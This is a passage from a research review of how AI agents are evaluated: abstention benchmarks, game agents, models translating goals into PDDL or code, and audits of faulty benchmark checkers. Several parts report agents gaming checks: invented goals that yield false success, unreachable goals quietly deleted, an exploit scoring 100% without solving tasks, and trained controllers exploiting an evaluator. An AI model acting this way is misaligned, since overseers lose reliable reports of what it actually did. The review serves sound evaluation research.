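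In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. One task in each pair can be done as given. The other is the same except for one change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing tool or two records that disagree. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it does the first task and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification on the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

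The table gives the overall score and how often the model stopped when it should have for the two kinds of change closest to an unreachable goal. The last two columns count only pairs in which the model handled the sound task correctly.

| Model | Pairs correct, all kinds | Stopped: conflicting constraints | Stopped: missing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 75.7% | 100% |
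| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 43.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 15.5% | 47.5% |

GPT-4o had the lowest overall score of the 17 models, which is another reason not to apply the hidden-PDDL rates to current agents. The two best models always detected a missing tool but often missed a contradiction. These rates also depend a lot on the benchmark, since GPT-4o refused 78% of contradictory requests when it only had to write a plan. Live tools may make a model more likely to act, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to tell.

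In this study, when the reason to stop appeared only in the results of tool calls, 74% of the agents that failed had already seen it and carried on. Other agents checked too late. For example, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Getting agents to inspect the state more often would prevent late checks, but it probably wouldn't stop agents from carrying on after they had seen a reason to stop.

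The overall scores make these agents look somewhat more dangerous than they are. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took no harmful action but never said it was declining. These runs account for almost half of the failures to stop. Many of the tasks are ambiguous or risky rather than impossible, so the agent should ask a question. A program checks whether the agent made a forbidden change, but GPT-5.4 judges the final message, and on about half of the tasks that judgement alone decides the result.

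*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024), a benchmark on Minecraft crafting, deliberately includes unsolvable tasks so that an agent has to decide whether it can make an item at all.

### Arcade games written in a formal language

GVGAI, a framework for testing programs on many video games, comes close to the missing experiment in which agents see the state after every action. Its games are written in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026) explains that a VGDL file defines how a two-dimensional game works and gives one or more level layouts.

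*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) connected language models to this framework. The game engine runs the VGDL rules and determines who has won, but the model receives the rules translated into English. As in the hidden-PDDL study, the formal text is used for checking and the model works from prose. At every step the model receives the rules, a text-character map, the available actions and its own position. Walking into a wall usually just uses up a step.

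GPT-4o-mini still had a win rate of about 10% across 118 games, and it failed 477 of the 540 levels. The researchers compared more models on six games, as well as OLETS, a search program that can try moves in a simulator.

| Win rate | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | Realsokoban | Sokoban | Zelda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 80% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 52% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 54.5% | 0% | 50% | 28.6% |
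| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLETS | 100% | 56% | 68% | 0% | 24% | 76% |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did far better than GPT-4o-mini in some games and beat OLETS at Sokoban. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well do better.

The main failure here is not reaching the goal, and the mistakes show that agents can receive the state without understanding it. Some agents kept walking into a wall between them and a key. In several games, the hero's symbol on the map changes from "nokey" to "withkey" when it picks up a key. Some models then behaved as if the hero had disappeared, although the prompt explained both symbols. o3-mini handled the same information correctly.

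The models saw only the current step, which might explain some of the aimless movement, but adding up to 20,000 tokens of history did not raise win rates in most games. The translation may also have caused some trouble, since a sample prompt includes strategy advice to avoid "enemies (gems)", which looks like a mistake.

Li and colleagues also measured the share of steps that had a real effect on the game, excluding idle turns, repeated bumps into walls and moves that cancel each other. About half of GPT-4o-mini's steps had a real effect. This measure is a poor substitute for a goal condition. The model never won X-Racer, where 94.5% of its steps had an effect, but it won every level of Deceptizelda, where only 32.6% did.

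### Minecraft tasks with a language model as the checker

In *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced Minecraft players gave 44 tasks, such as fetching a pickaxe or harvesting wheat to make bread, to an agent that ran on GPT-4o. The agent split each task into subtasks, each with its dependencies, parameters and a success criterion. If a parameter was missing, such as the type of pickaxe, the agent could ask the player one question. It then wrote code to act in the game. Of the 216 subtasks, 71 (about 33%) failed.

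The researchers describe their checks as machine-checkable, but the checker is a prompted language model and the success criterion is text. The model compares the inventory, position and surroundings before and after the subtask, reads the recent chat, and returns a verdict with a confidence score. This is better evidence than the agent's own report, but no program evaluates a formula, so the 33% figure depends on how well the model judges. For "harvest 5 wheat", a formula over the inventory would be more reliable.

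The most common failures were faults in the agent's code (24 cases) and missing or misused tools (10). The tool problems resemble disallowed actions, since an agent that tries to harvest crops with a pickaxe has ignored what the action requires. In 13 other cases the agent misunderstood the context or could not tell what the player was referring to with phrases such as "the block I'm looking at". These are failures in turning what a person wants into a written task. Five of the eight players got a failed task to work by simplifying it or adding details. Because the study used one model and made no comparison, it is more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how often they occur.

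### Rules that agents understand but apply too late

In all of these experiments, looking at the state does no harm. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built 60 small worlds where looking can do harm, and tested several recent models on them in November 2026.

In one of them, a dance can go ahead only if the troupe's dragon head was on the van on Saturday and the troupe goes to the right gate. The agent can read records on Sunday, then travel back in time once and change one thing, such as by loading the head. A notice names the right gate, and a photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was still in the hall. The head is left behind 7 times in 10.

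Under the rules in the prompt, whatever the agent has read will still be true after it travels back. If it reads only the notice, it can load the head and is certain to succeed. If it also looks at the photo, its chance of success falls to 30%, because there is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head in the hall, in which case the agent can no longer load it.

Half the worlds contain a harmful record like the photo. An exact solver calculated the best policy for each world, and these policies would have succeeded in 91% of the runs.

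| Model | Read the harmful record | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule. After a harmful record had blocked the change they needed, Haiku attempted that change in only 5% of cases and Luna in 2%. Sonnet attempted it in 39%, but almost always said that it would fail. These models recognised an impossible goal much more reliably than the agents in the hidden-PDDL study, probably because the record they had just read directly contradicted the change. However, they had not worked out the consequence of reading the record before they read it. In one run, Haiku correctly calculated that it had a 60% chance of success if it read nothing, and noted that the record might make the task impossible. It still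 read the record, without working out that this would cut its chance to 30%.

Zhang then added one sentence to the rule: "In other words, reading a record can make some changes impossible." This follows from the rule and names no particular record. It removed about a third of Luna's harmful reads and half of Haiku's and Sonnet's. When the same reminder appeared under every record, the rate of harmful reads fell to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet. A note naming the exact fact each record would lock did no better, so the models could work that out once prompted. They still read the records they needed in 95–100% of runs, so the reminder did not simply discourage reading. None of the changes helped GPT-4o-mini.

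The exact rates depend on the rule's wording. A paraphrase raised Sonnet's rate of harmful reads by 21 points and lowered Luna's. The stories are also small and artificial. Zhang drafted them with a Claude model, although the solver's answers agreed with all 420 solutions from independent model runs.

Writers of task specifications could state a consequence beside the action that causes it, as well as in the general rules. An action schema already does this, but a prose version can easily separate the two. Zhang proposes testing the idea with reminders in tool descriptions. It may not carry over, because hints about effects in function documentation made no measurable difference on another tool-use benchmark.

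## Measurements of how accurately language models write specifications

People wrote most of the specifications in the experiments so far, but models increasingly write them. For example, a user types "get the gem into the hall and leave the door alone", a model translates this into a formal goal condition, and a planner or checker uses it. The user may not be able to read the condition, so a mistranslation can go unnoticed until the agent has acted on it.

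### Planetarium: valid files for the wrong task

GPT-4o nearly always wrote PDDL tasks that had a solution, but most did not match the description it was given. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave the model a domain file and an English description of a start state and a goal, and asked it to write the task file. Of the files it wrote, 96.1% could be parsed as PDDL and 94.4% had a valid plan, but only 24.8% correctly represented the described task. The tasks came from Blocksworld, Gripper and a simplified version of Floortile. Some descriptions listed every fact, while others summarised, for example by asking for each stack of blocks to be turned upside down.

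A program can't tell whether a file is correct by comparing its text with a reference file, because many different files describe the same task. In the vault game, these two goals accept exactly the same 24 reachable states:

```
(:goal (in gem hall))
(:goal (and (in gem hall) (not (locked vault))))
```

The gem can't leave the vault until the hero unlocks or breaks the door, and no action locks it again, so the extra requirement is always met by the time the gem is in the hall. If the gem started in the cellar, the goals would differ, because the hero could fetch it without touching the vault.

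Zuo and colleagues call two tasks in the same domain equivalent if a one-to-one renaming turns one task into the other. The same renaming has to match the two start states and the two sets of goal states. Their program checks this in three steps:

1. It draws the start state and the goal as graphs, with a node for each object and each fact, and links from every fact to its objects.
2. It adds to each goal any fact that must be true in every reachable goal state.
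3. It looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two tasks' graphs identical.

Suppose the reference task starts with block a on block b and ends with b on a. A model's file calls the blocks x and y, starts with x on y, and ends with y on x. Matching a with x and b with y makes the two files identical, so the model's file is correct. If the file instead ended with x on y, the program would reject it, because a would have to match x in the start state but y in the goal. Checking the start and the goal separately would miss this error, since both files have a tower of two blocks in each. When a description leaves the choice of blocks open, as in "make a tower of height 3", the program does match the start and the goal separately.

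The researchers prove that this procedure gives the right answer, but step 2 relies on rules they wrote by hand for each of the three domains. Anyone with a new game would have to write such rules first, or list all the reachable states if the game is small enough. The method also needs a correct file to compare against, which a benchmark can provide but a person asking a model for a translation doesn't have.

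GPT-4o probably misunderstood tasks less often than the 24.8% figure suggests. The benchmark's Blocksworld and Gripper domains don't divide objects into types, but the models repeatedly added them, perhaps because many published versions of these domains have types. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake. A file with added types doesn't match the domain the model was given, but its goal may still be correct. The added types don't explain all the errors, though. Training on the benchmark's own examples should have taught a model which domains have types, yet the best model after such training, Gemma 2 27B, reached only 34.2%.

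### Ninety goals for testing video games

In September 2026, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood reported much higher scores on a narrower task, in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. They work at Filuta AI, a company that uses planners to test video games. An expert writes the domain file once for each game, and software reads the start state from the running game. Only the goal changes from test to test, so the model writes only the goal.

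Employees of the company wrote 90 goals for eight domains, four standard planning domains and four modelled on video games. Most of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL or seen the domain files. Half of the goals, such as "hide under a staircase" and "jump ten times", cannot be expressed with the available predicates and objects. For these, the model was supposed to reply that the goal could not be expressed and briefly explain why.

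| Model | Correct | Invented a goal | Refused an expressible goal | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy rates and covers wrong or unreadable translations of expressible goals. The best and worst models differ by only three goals, too few to rank them.

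These scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 24.8%. GPT-4o had to write the objects, the start state and the goal, and one wrong fact anywhere made the whole file wrong. Most Blocksworld tasks in Planetarium contain more than 40 facts. If a model got each fact right 99% of the time, and errors were independent, it would get all 40 facts right in only 67% of files. The 2025 models wrote only the goal, and a model that refused every request would have scored 50%. Many of the expressible goals also translate almost word for word, such as "Shot 1 must contain cocktail 4".

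The judging also differed between the two studies. A PDDL expert read every translation that did not exactly match a prepared answer, and could accept any goal with the right meaning. For the inexpressible goals, a program counted any refusal as correct, whatever reason the model gave. The newer models are probably better translators than GPT-4o, but the studies don't show by how much.

### Why an invented goal is the worst error

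Suppose the owner of the vault wants the gem in the hall unscratched, but the game has no predicate for scratches. If a model writes `(in gem hall)` anyway, the goal is readable and the hero can reach it. The planner finds a plan, the checker confirms the result, and the owner receives a report of success, although nothing checked the gem for scratches. A mistaken refusal does less harm because the owner sees it at once and can rephrase the request.

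Balyo and colleagues call an invented goal a "false positive" and a mistaken refusal a "false negative". These terms describe errors in the translation, not in a checker's verdict on what an agent did. But an invented goal easily leads to a false positive from the checker too, because the checker passes a task the agent never did.

The six models invented goals in 18 of 270 cases (about 7%), and these made up more than half of their errors. The rate would probably be higher for someone who simply asks a chatbot for a PDDL goal, because the study's prompt lists reasons why a goal might be inexpressible and tells the model how to respond in that case. The researchers added the reasons after an earlier prompt led to many invented goals.

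Some of the inexpressible requests, such as "Verify you can't shoot when there is no ammo", are claims about every possible run rather than goals, which describe how a single run should end. A tester could instead ask a planner to find a run in which the player shoots without ammunition. Even if the planner proved that none exists, the game itself might still have the bug.

The researchers also found that models did worse when the prompt included a long start state, so the final prompt lists only the objects. Without the start state, a model can't detect that a goal is already true before the test begins, and the accuracy scores don't reflect this limitation.

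### Goal conditions written as code

A goal condition can also be an ordinary program function that takes a state and returns true or false. *SEES* (2026) describes a system that improves robots in simulation and uses GPT-5.6-Sol, a recent OpenAI model, to write such functions. The model receives the task instruction, the names of the relevant objects, and documentation for the functions that query the simulator. To check whether a robot has picked up a cup, for example, its code can call a function that reports whether the robot is grasping an object.

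The researchers compared these functions with the official checks in RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. They ran both on 900 attempts at 18 short tasks and counted an attempt as successful once a check returned true for three consecutive frames. The two checks agreed on 97.8% of individual frames and on the final outcome of 95.9% of attempts.

The two checks agreed on every attempt in 13 of the 18 tasks. All of the roughly 37 disagreements were in the other five tasks, where they made up about 15% of attempts. An author who used a generated check for a new task would not know which group the task belonged to.

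Most of the errors seem to be false negatives. The generated checks passed 96.4% of the successful frames. The average of this rate and the corresponding rate for unsuccessful frames was 98.2%, so the generated checks must have failed close to 100% of the frames that the official check failed.

These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. The tasks are short, and the simulator sometimes has functions that come close to expressing the goal already. Agreement with an official check is also not quite the same as accuracy, because people make mistakes when they write checks too. The attempts came from a robot model that had not trained against the generated checks. Such training would reward the model for reaching states that a check wrongly accepts, which could lower the agreement rate.

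### Writing the action rules

When no domain file exists, a model has to write the action schemas as well. *TEXT2WORLD* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 101 domains. The prompts explained each predicate and action in English but deliberately left out the preconditions and effects, so the models had to infer them. For the vault game, such a prompt might explain that `unlock` opens the door of a locked room, without mentioning the key.

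The F1 score measures how well a model's list of preconditions matches the correct list. If p is the share of the model's preconditions that are correct, and r is the share of the correct preconditions that the model included, then

F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

A model that wrote at(hall) and locked(r) for `unlock` but omitted holding(key) would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, for an F1 score of 0.8. Despite the high score, the hero could unlock the vault without the key, and so without going to the cellar. The score can also be too low when a model states a rule correctly in a different form.

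| | Readable files | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 57.6% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, up to three corrections | 89.1% | 65.0% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 49.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o, up to three corrections | 75.2% | 56.4% | 56.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the 16 models, all from early 2025 or before. For each correction, the model received the syntax errors that a validator had found. An unreadable file counts as zero, so corrections raise the F1 averages just by making more files readable. For DeepSeek-R1, they made another 16.8% of the files readable but added only 7.4 points to the precondition score. These files therefore averaged about 44%, compared with about 80% for the files that were readable from the start. They may have described harder domains, but syntax errors also don't show whether a model's rules are right.

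The models mostly erred by leaving out essential preconditions or effects. This is partly due to the test, because a description may not mention, for example, that a door needs a key. Scores improved consistently when the descriptions stated the preconditions and effects, so an author who knows a rule should state it even when it seems obvious.

Having another model review the rules may not help much. Hu and colleagues had a model and human annotators look for errors in the same generated rules, and the model agreed with the annotators barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

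### Games written as Python programs

Models have done better at writing game rules in Python, with tests to guide them. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five complete games played by random players. The model wrote functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state and decide when the game is over. The researchers' software turned each recorded move into tests and sent any failures back to the model until the program passed every test or it reached the limit on model calls.

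This produced correct programs for all five games without hidden information, including a variant of chess and a variant of tic-tac-toe that the researchers had invented. In Świechowski and colleagues' GDL experiments, the same model sometimes got the next state wrong when it simulated a game itself, an error that a correct program avoids however long the game lasts.

Games with hidden information were harder. The programs for Leduc poker, Bargaining and Hand of War passed every test from the recorded games but got between 0.2% and 1.9% of new moves wrong. Five recorded games can't cover every situation, so a program can pass their tests and still contain errors. The method failed on gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase. After 500 model calls, the program was right on only 75% or 79% of new moves (the paper gives both figures).

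In a stricter version, the recordings never included the hidden information, so the tests could check only whether the program's guesses about it were consistent with what a player had seen. The program for Bargaining passed all of these tests but only 67% of new ones.

Without tests and repair, the results look more like those of Planetarium. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write programs for seven games in a single attempt. The programs passed 98.4% of the checks on form, such as whether the code ran and contained the required functions, but only 33.8% of the checks on whether the game followed its rules. A language model wrote the expected outcomes for the rule checks, so some of those outcomes may be wrong. GPT-4o is also an old model, but the results show again that well-formed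 code is weak evidence that the rules are right.

### Goals that are missing from the file

Even a perfect translation leaves out anything the person wanted but did not mention. For example, the goal `in(gem, hall)` leaves out the door. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, November 2026) tested whether models can work out such missing goals. Sikes and Sreedharan generated planning tasks with two to six goal facts and deleted at least one from the file. The model received the shortened file, the domain, a description of what the person believed about the start state, and the plan the person had in mind. A program generated all of this, so the test did not involve real people's wishes.

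The owner's plan is strong evidence of goals missing from the file. If the file asks only for (in gem hall) but the plan includes taking the key back to the cellar, that detour reveals another goal, because the plans in this experiment were the shortest ones that met all of the owner's goals. Real people's plans are less informative because they contain habits and wasted steps. Even a shortest plan leaves some doubt, because it can have effects the owner didn't specifically want, such as leaving the vault unlocked in the key plan.

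The table gives the share of tasks in which a model named exactly the right hidden goals. In the rows marked "after questions", the model first asked questions, and another model that knew the goals answered them.

| | Blocksworld | Childsnack | Driverlog | Rovers | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27% | 25% | 45% | 56% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after questions | 35% | 22% | 45% | 52% | 16% |
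| Gemma-4-26B | 18% | 24% | 32% | 29% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-26B, after questions | 55% | 32% | 42% | 39% | 9% |

Questions helped Gemma in every domain, though only slightly in Satellite. They made little difference to Qwen outside Blocksworld, which may be partly because Qwen added unwanted goals more often after the questions. About 11% of its answers included goals that the person did not have before the questions, and 36% did afterwards. Unwanted goals are also harmful because they can create false negatives.

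The model that answered the questions was also unreliable. It sometimes listed all the goals outright, which left nothing to work out, and sometimes gave false information. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much a model would learn by questioning a person.

It also does not show whether models notice a missing goal on their own, because the models were told that the file might not contain all of the person's goals and were asked to name the rest. No model asked a question unless told to, but this is weak evidence because the prompts required a final answer. The models are fairly small, and larger ones might do better. For models of this size, the scores may be optimistic, because an ordinary user's request would contain neither the warning nor a complete plan.

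### What feedback from a planner can repair

A common way to fix faulty specifications is to run a planner on them and send any error message back to the model. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PDDLego+, a system that does this in text games where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The model writes both the domain file and the task file, starting from little more than the names and parameters of the actions, and updates them as the agent explores.

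If the planner can't read the files or finds no plan, the model receives the planner's message as feedback. If the planner finds a plan but the game rejects one of the actions, the model receives the game's message, for example that a door is closed. The model has up to five retries for each error.

| Success rate with o3-mini | CoinCollector (exploring rooms) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|
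| Model chooses actions directly | 52% | 5% |
| Model writes PDDL, no repair | 49% | 3% |
| Model writes PDDL, with repair | 86% | 38% |

Repair clearly helped o3-mini. Across four models and two games, PDDLego+ had the highest success rate in six of the eight model-game combinations. PDDLego+ depends on game messages that explain why an action failed, since a message such as "nothing happened" gives the model little information to use in a repair.

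Whether feedback can reveal an error depends on what the error does to the plan. The vault game provides an example of each case.

| Error | What happens | Does feedback reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A missing bracket | The planner can't read the file | Yes |
| The goal requires the gem in the hall and the vault locked | The planner searches every state and finds no plan | Yes |
| `unlock` doesn't require the key | The game refuses the action | Only if the plan includes `unlock` |
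| `break_door` requires the key | The shortest plan takes eight actions instead of five, and works | No |
| The goal is in(key, hall) instead of in(gem, hall) | The planner finds a four-action plan, and it works | No |

A planner checks only whether the written actions can lead from the written start state to the written goal. It reports a failure if the goal is unreachable, but it accepts a wrong goal that is reachable. Of GPT-4o's files in Planetarium, a planner would have rejected the 5.6% that had no valid plan and accepted another 69.6% that had a plan but were incorrect.

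Even when a planner reports that no plan exists, it doesn't identify the cause, which could be an error in the goal, the start state or an action schema. If the owner wants the vault locked again, the right repair might be to add a missing `lock` action. The easiest repair is to delete `(locked vault)` from the goal, which lets the planner find a plan but changes the owner's request without warning. In PDDLego+, some models kept writing the same unreachable goal after the planner had rejected it.

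A model can complete a game with wrong action rules if the errors don't matter in that game. Gong and colleagues examined ten domain files that o3-mini had written in runs where it found the coin, and only three were complete. Five lacked a parameter in the action for opening doors, and two left the condition about closed doors out of the action for moving. When reused in new games, the complete files led to success in 20 of 30 attempts and the flawed ones in 28 of 70.

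Finding a wrong goal requires comparing it with what the person wanted. One way is to show the person a plan to accept or reject. Another is to describe a few final states, mark each as acceptable or not, and have a program evaluate the goal formula on them. The second method works without a correct formula to compare against, but it can't reveal a mistake that doesn't change the result for any of the chosen states.

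## Audits of goal checkers and of agents' claims to have finished

Since 2025, several groups have tested the checkers of published benchmarks by finding or building cases where a checker's verdict conflicts with the task instruction. Other work compares checkers' verdicts with agents' claims about whether they succeeded.

### Passing by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which distinguishes two requirements. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means the checker's verdict correctly shows whether the agent did the task. They surveyed 17 widely used benchmarks and assessed ten in detail. Seven of the ten had faults in task validity, and seven had faults in outcome validity.

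One of the ten was tau-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change a company's database. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The checker compares the final database with the one a correct run would leave, and in these tasks a correct run leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore passed all of them and scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

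The goal formula is correct even though it is already true at the start, because a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged. The check is still flawed, because a pass doesn't show whether the agent understood the airline's rules.

Comparing the whole final state with a reference also differs from evaluating a goal condition. A checker that required the exact state left by the eight-step key plan would accept only one of the vault game's 24 goal states. It would fail a hero who did everything right and then put the key down, but it would catch a broken door, which the goal condition does not cover. According to the checklist, such checkers should accept every final state that a successful run could leave, and should check the parts of the state that should not change.

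Later repairs mostly dealt with individual tasks. A Princeton leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known faults, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has adopted many corrections from users.

Even after these repairs, an agent that does nothing can probably still pass some tasks. The March 2026 release of the successor, tau2-bench, still scores airline tasks by comparing databases and checking replies for required information, according to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026). It also still has many tasks in which the agent should refuse, according to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026). An agent that does nothing would presumably pass any of these that require no particular information in the replies.

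A simple remedy is to publish the scores of trivial agents beside the others, as the checklist recommends. Another is to pair each impossible task with a possible one, as AgentAbstain does.

### What a small error rate does to a score

Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its runs, and a checker passes 95% of the successes and 5% of the failures. In 1,000 runs, the checker passes 95 of the 100 successes and 45 of the 900 failures. The reported success rate is 14%, and about a third of the 140 passes are false.

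In general, if p is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the checker passes, and f the share of failures that it passes, the reported rate is

r = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

The same checker produces very different results at other success rates.

| True success rate | Reported rate | Share of passes that are false | Share of fails that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% | under 0.1% |
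| 10% | 14% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 0.6% | 32% |

False positives distort the reported success rate most on tasks that agents rarely complete, and false negatives distort it most on tasks that they nearly always complete. If a checker misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures, the reported rate is correct when the true rate is 50%, because the two kinds of error cancel. The true rate can be calculated as p = (r − f)/(s − f), where r is the reported rate, s is the fraction of successful attempts that the checker passes, and f is the fraction of failed attempts that it passes. Few benchmarks publish either s or f.

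Retrying until the checker passes a run doesn't solve the problem. For the agent in the 10% row, if attempts are independent, the accepted run is still a failure about a third of the time. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) also notes that false positives can limit the accuracy resampling can reach.

Checker errors matter more when the verdict is also a training reward, because training changes how often they occur. If the 45 false passes were random, success would earn a reward 95% of the time and failure only 5%, so training would still favour success. But a program makes the same mistake every time it checks the same state. Suppose all 45 come from one kind of failure, such as stopping with the gem in hand, which the checker always passes. An agent that learns to fail only in this way is rewarded every time, more often than the 95% for an agent that does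 the task. The checker's false-positive rate then rises from 5% before training to 100%.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes an accidental case in which controllers trained on tau2-bench to choose an agent's next step chose to hand the customer to a human in all 6,771 test decisions. The researchers had cut the training runs short, and the evaluator gave credit only to runs that the agent or customer had ended. Handing over was the only action that ended a run by itself, so every other action scored zero.

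Checkers can also be deliberately defeated. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks.

### Sixty-one defects in robot simulators

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) audited the checkers for 142 tasks in three robot simulators (RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo). These checkers are hand-written programs that read the simulator's state. Developers often test them on a demonstration by a scripted expert, which shows only that the checker accepts one correct run.

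The audit used a language model to look for other cases:

1. The model wrote down what the instruction requires and, separately, what the checker's code accepts.
2. It proposed up to four states per task where the two should disagree, and predicted the checker's verdict on each.
3. It built each state in the simulator, with real robot motions where possible, and ran the unmodified checker.
4. Another model, which saw images of the scene but not the code, decided whether the verdict was wrong.

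The model proposed 568 states, and the checker gave the predicted verdict on 183. The image review rejected about two-thirds of these, and merging duplicates left 61 defects in 49 tasks. Two people confirmed all 61. The audit may well have missed other defects, because the model proposed at most four states per task.

Song and colleagues call a false positive a "phantom success" and a false negative a "silent failure".

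| Cause | False positives | False negatives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | 0 | A bottle passes as shaken when the robot has only lifted it |
| Unstated requirement | 0 | 15 | Two correctly lifted bottles fail because they are not at the table's centre |
| Indirect signal | 10 | 6 | An object passes as placed on a stand while the gripper holds it 21 cm above |
| Loose geometry | 10 | 0 | A straw lying across a cup's rim passes as inside the cup |
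| Verdict too early | 3 | 0 | A stack of blocks passes while it is toppling |

In the stand example, the checker tests whether the robot has sent the command to open its gripper, not whether the fingers have let go. Someone reading only the goal formula could not find this fault, because the predicate is named for the intended condition.

RoboCasa365's official checks had 17 false positives and one false negative, so some of their disagreements with model-written success functions may be the official checks' mistakes. RoboDojo had more false negatives (nine) than false positives (three).

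The researchers then repaired the checkers and scored the same runs with the original and repaired versions. The runs came from robot-control models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements.

| Model and simulator | Original success rate | After repair | Passes reversed | Fails reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, RoboTwin 2.0 | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin 2.0 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 10.2% | 1.6% |
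| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, RoboCasa365 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 12.5% | 2.2% |
| VPP, RoboDojo | 30.0% | 39.1% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

These figures also show that a checker's error rate depends on which agent it is checking. If the repaired verdicts are right, the original RoboTwin checkers passed about 31% of LingBot-VA's failures but only 8% of π0.5's, possibly because a stronger model's failures are more often near misses. On one task, ringing a bell, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20% after the repair, while LingBot-VA kept all its successes. A correction based on one agent's error rate could therefore be badly wrong for another.

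The repairs did not change the overall rankings in any of the three simulators, but an earlier audit found that repairs can change the rankings on single tasks. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identified 22 bugs in seven robot benchmarks, starting from tasks where a sped-up version of a model had suspiciously beaten the original. On one task, fixing the bugs raised the original's success rate by 52.8 percentage points and moved it from last place to first. Such reversals are probably less common elsewhere, because the researchers chose these tasks for their odd results.

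Chen and colleagues also found a task that a robot could pass by doing nothing. In RoboCasa, an earlier version of RoboCasa365, the program could pick the same counter as the source and the destination, in which case the object was already at its destination when the robot started. In another benchmark, the instruction was to turn a stove on, but the checker required it to be off.

Mismatches between instructions and checkers can account for many apparent failures. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, cites a study that traced 98 of one agent's 413 failures to checker criteria that the instructions left out or contradicted.

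### Wrong fails and tools that report the wrong result

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged each run from its actions and screenshots, and people reviewed every disagreement and a sample of the agreements. Dong and colleagues found that 23 of the benchmarks' verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these runs the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task or its environment was broken. For example, one task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

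Checks on state varied in accuracy. OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, wrongly failed 8 of 57 runs because its checkers did not accept some valid solutions. WorkArena, which checks records in business software, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, although a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. The study did not examine passes, so it gives no estimate of false positives.

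Researchers may blame the agent for a checker's errors. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 defects, 24 of them false negatives, that its researchers found in their own checkers while building a suite of coding tasks. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

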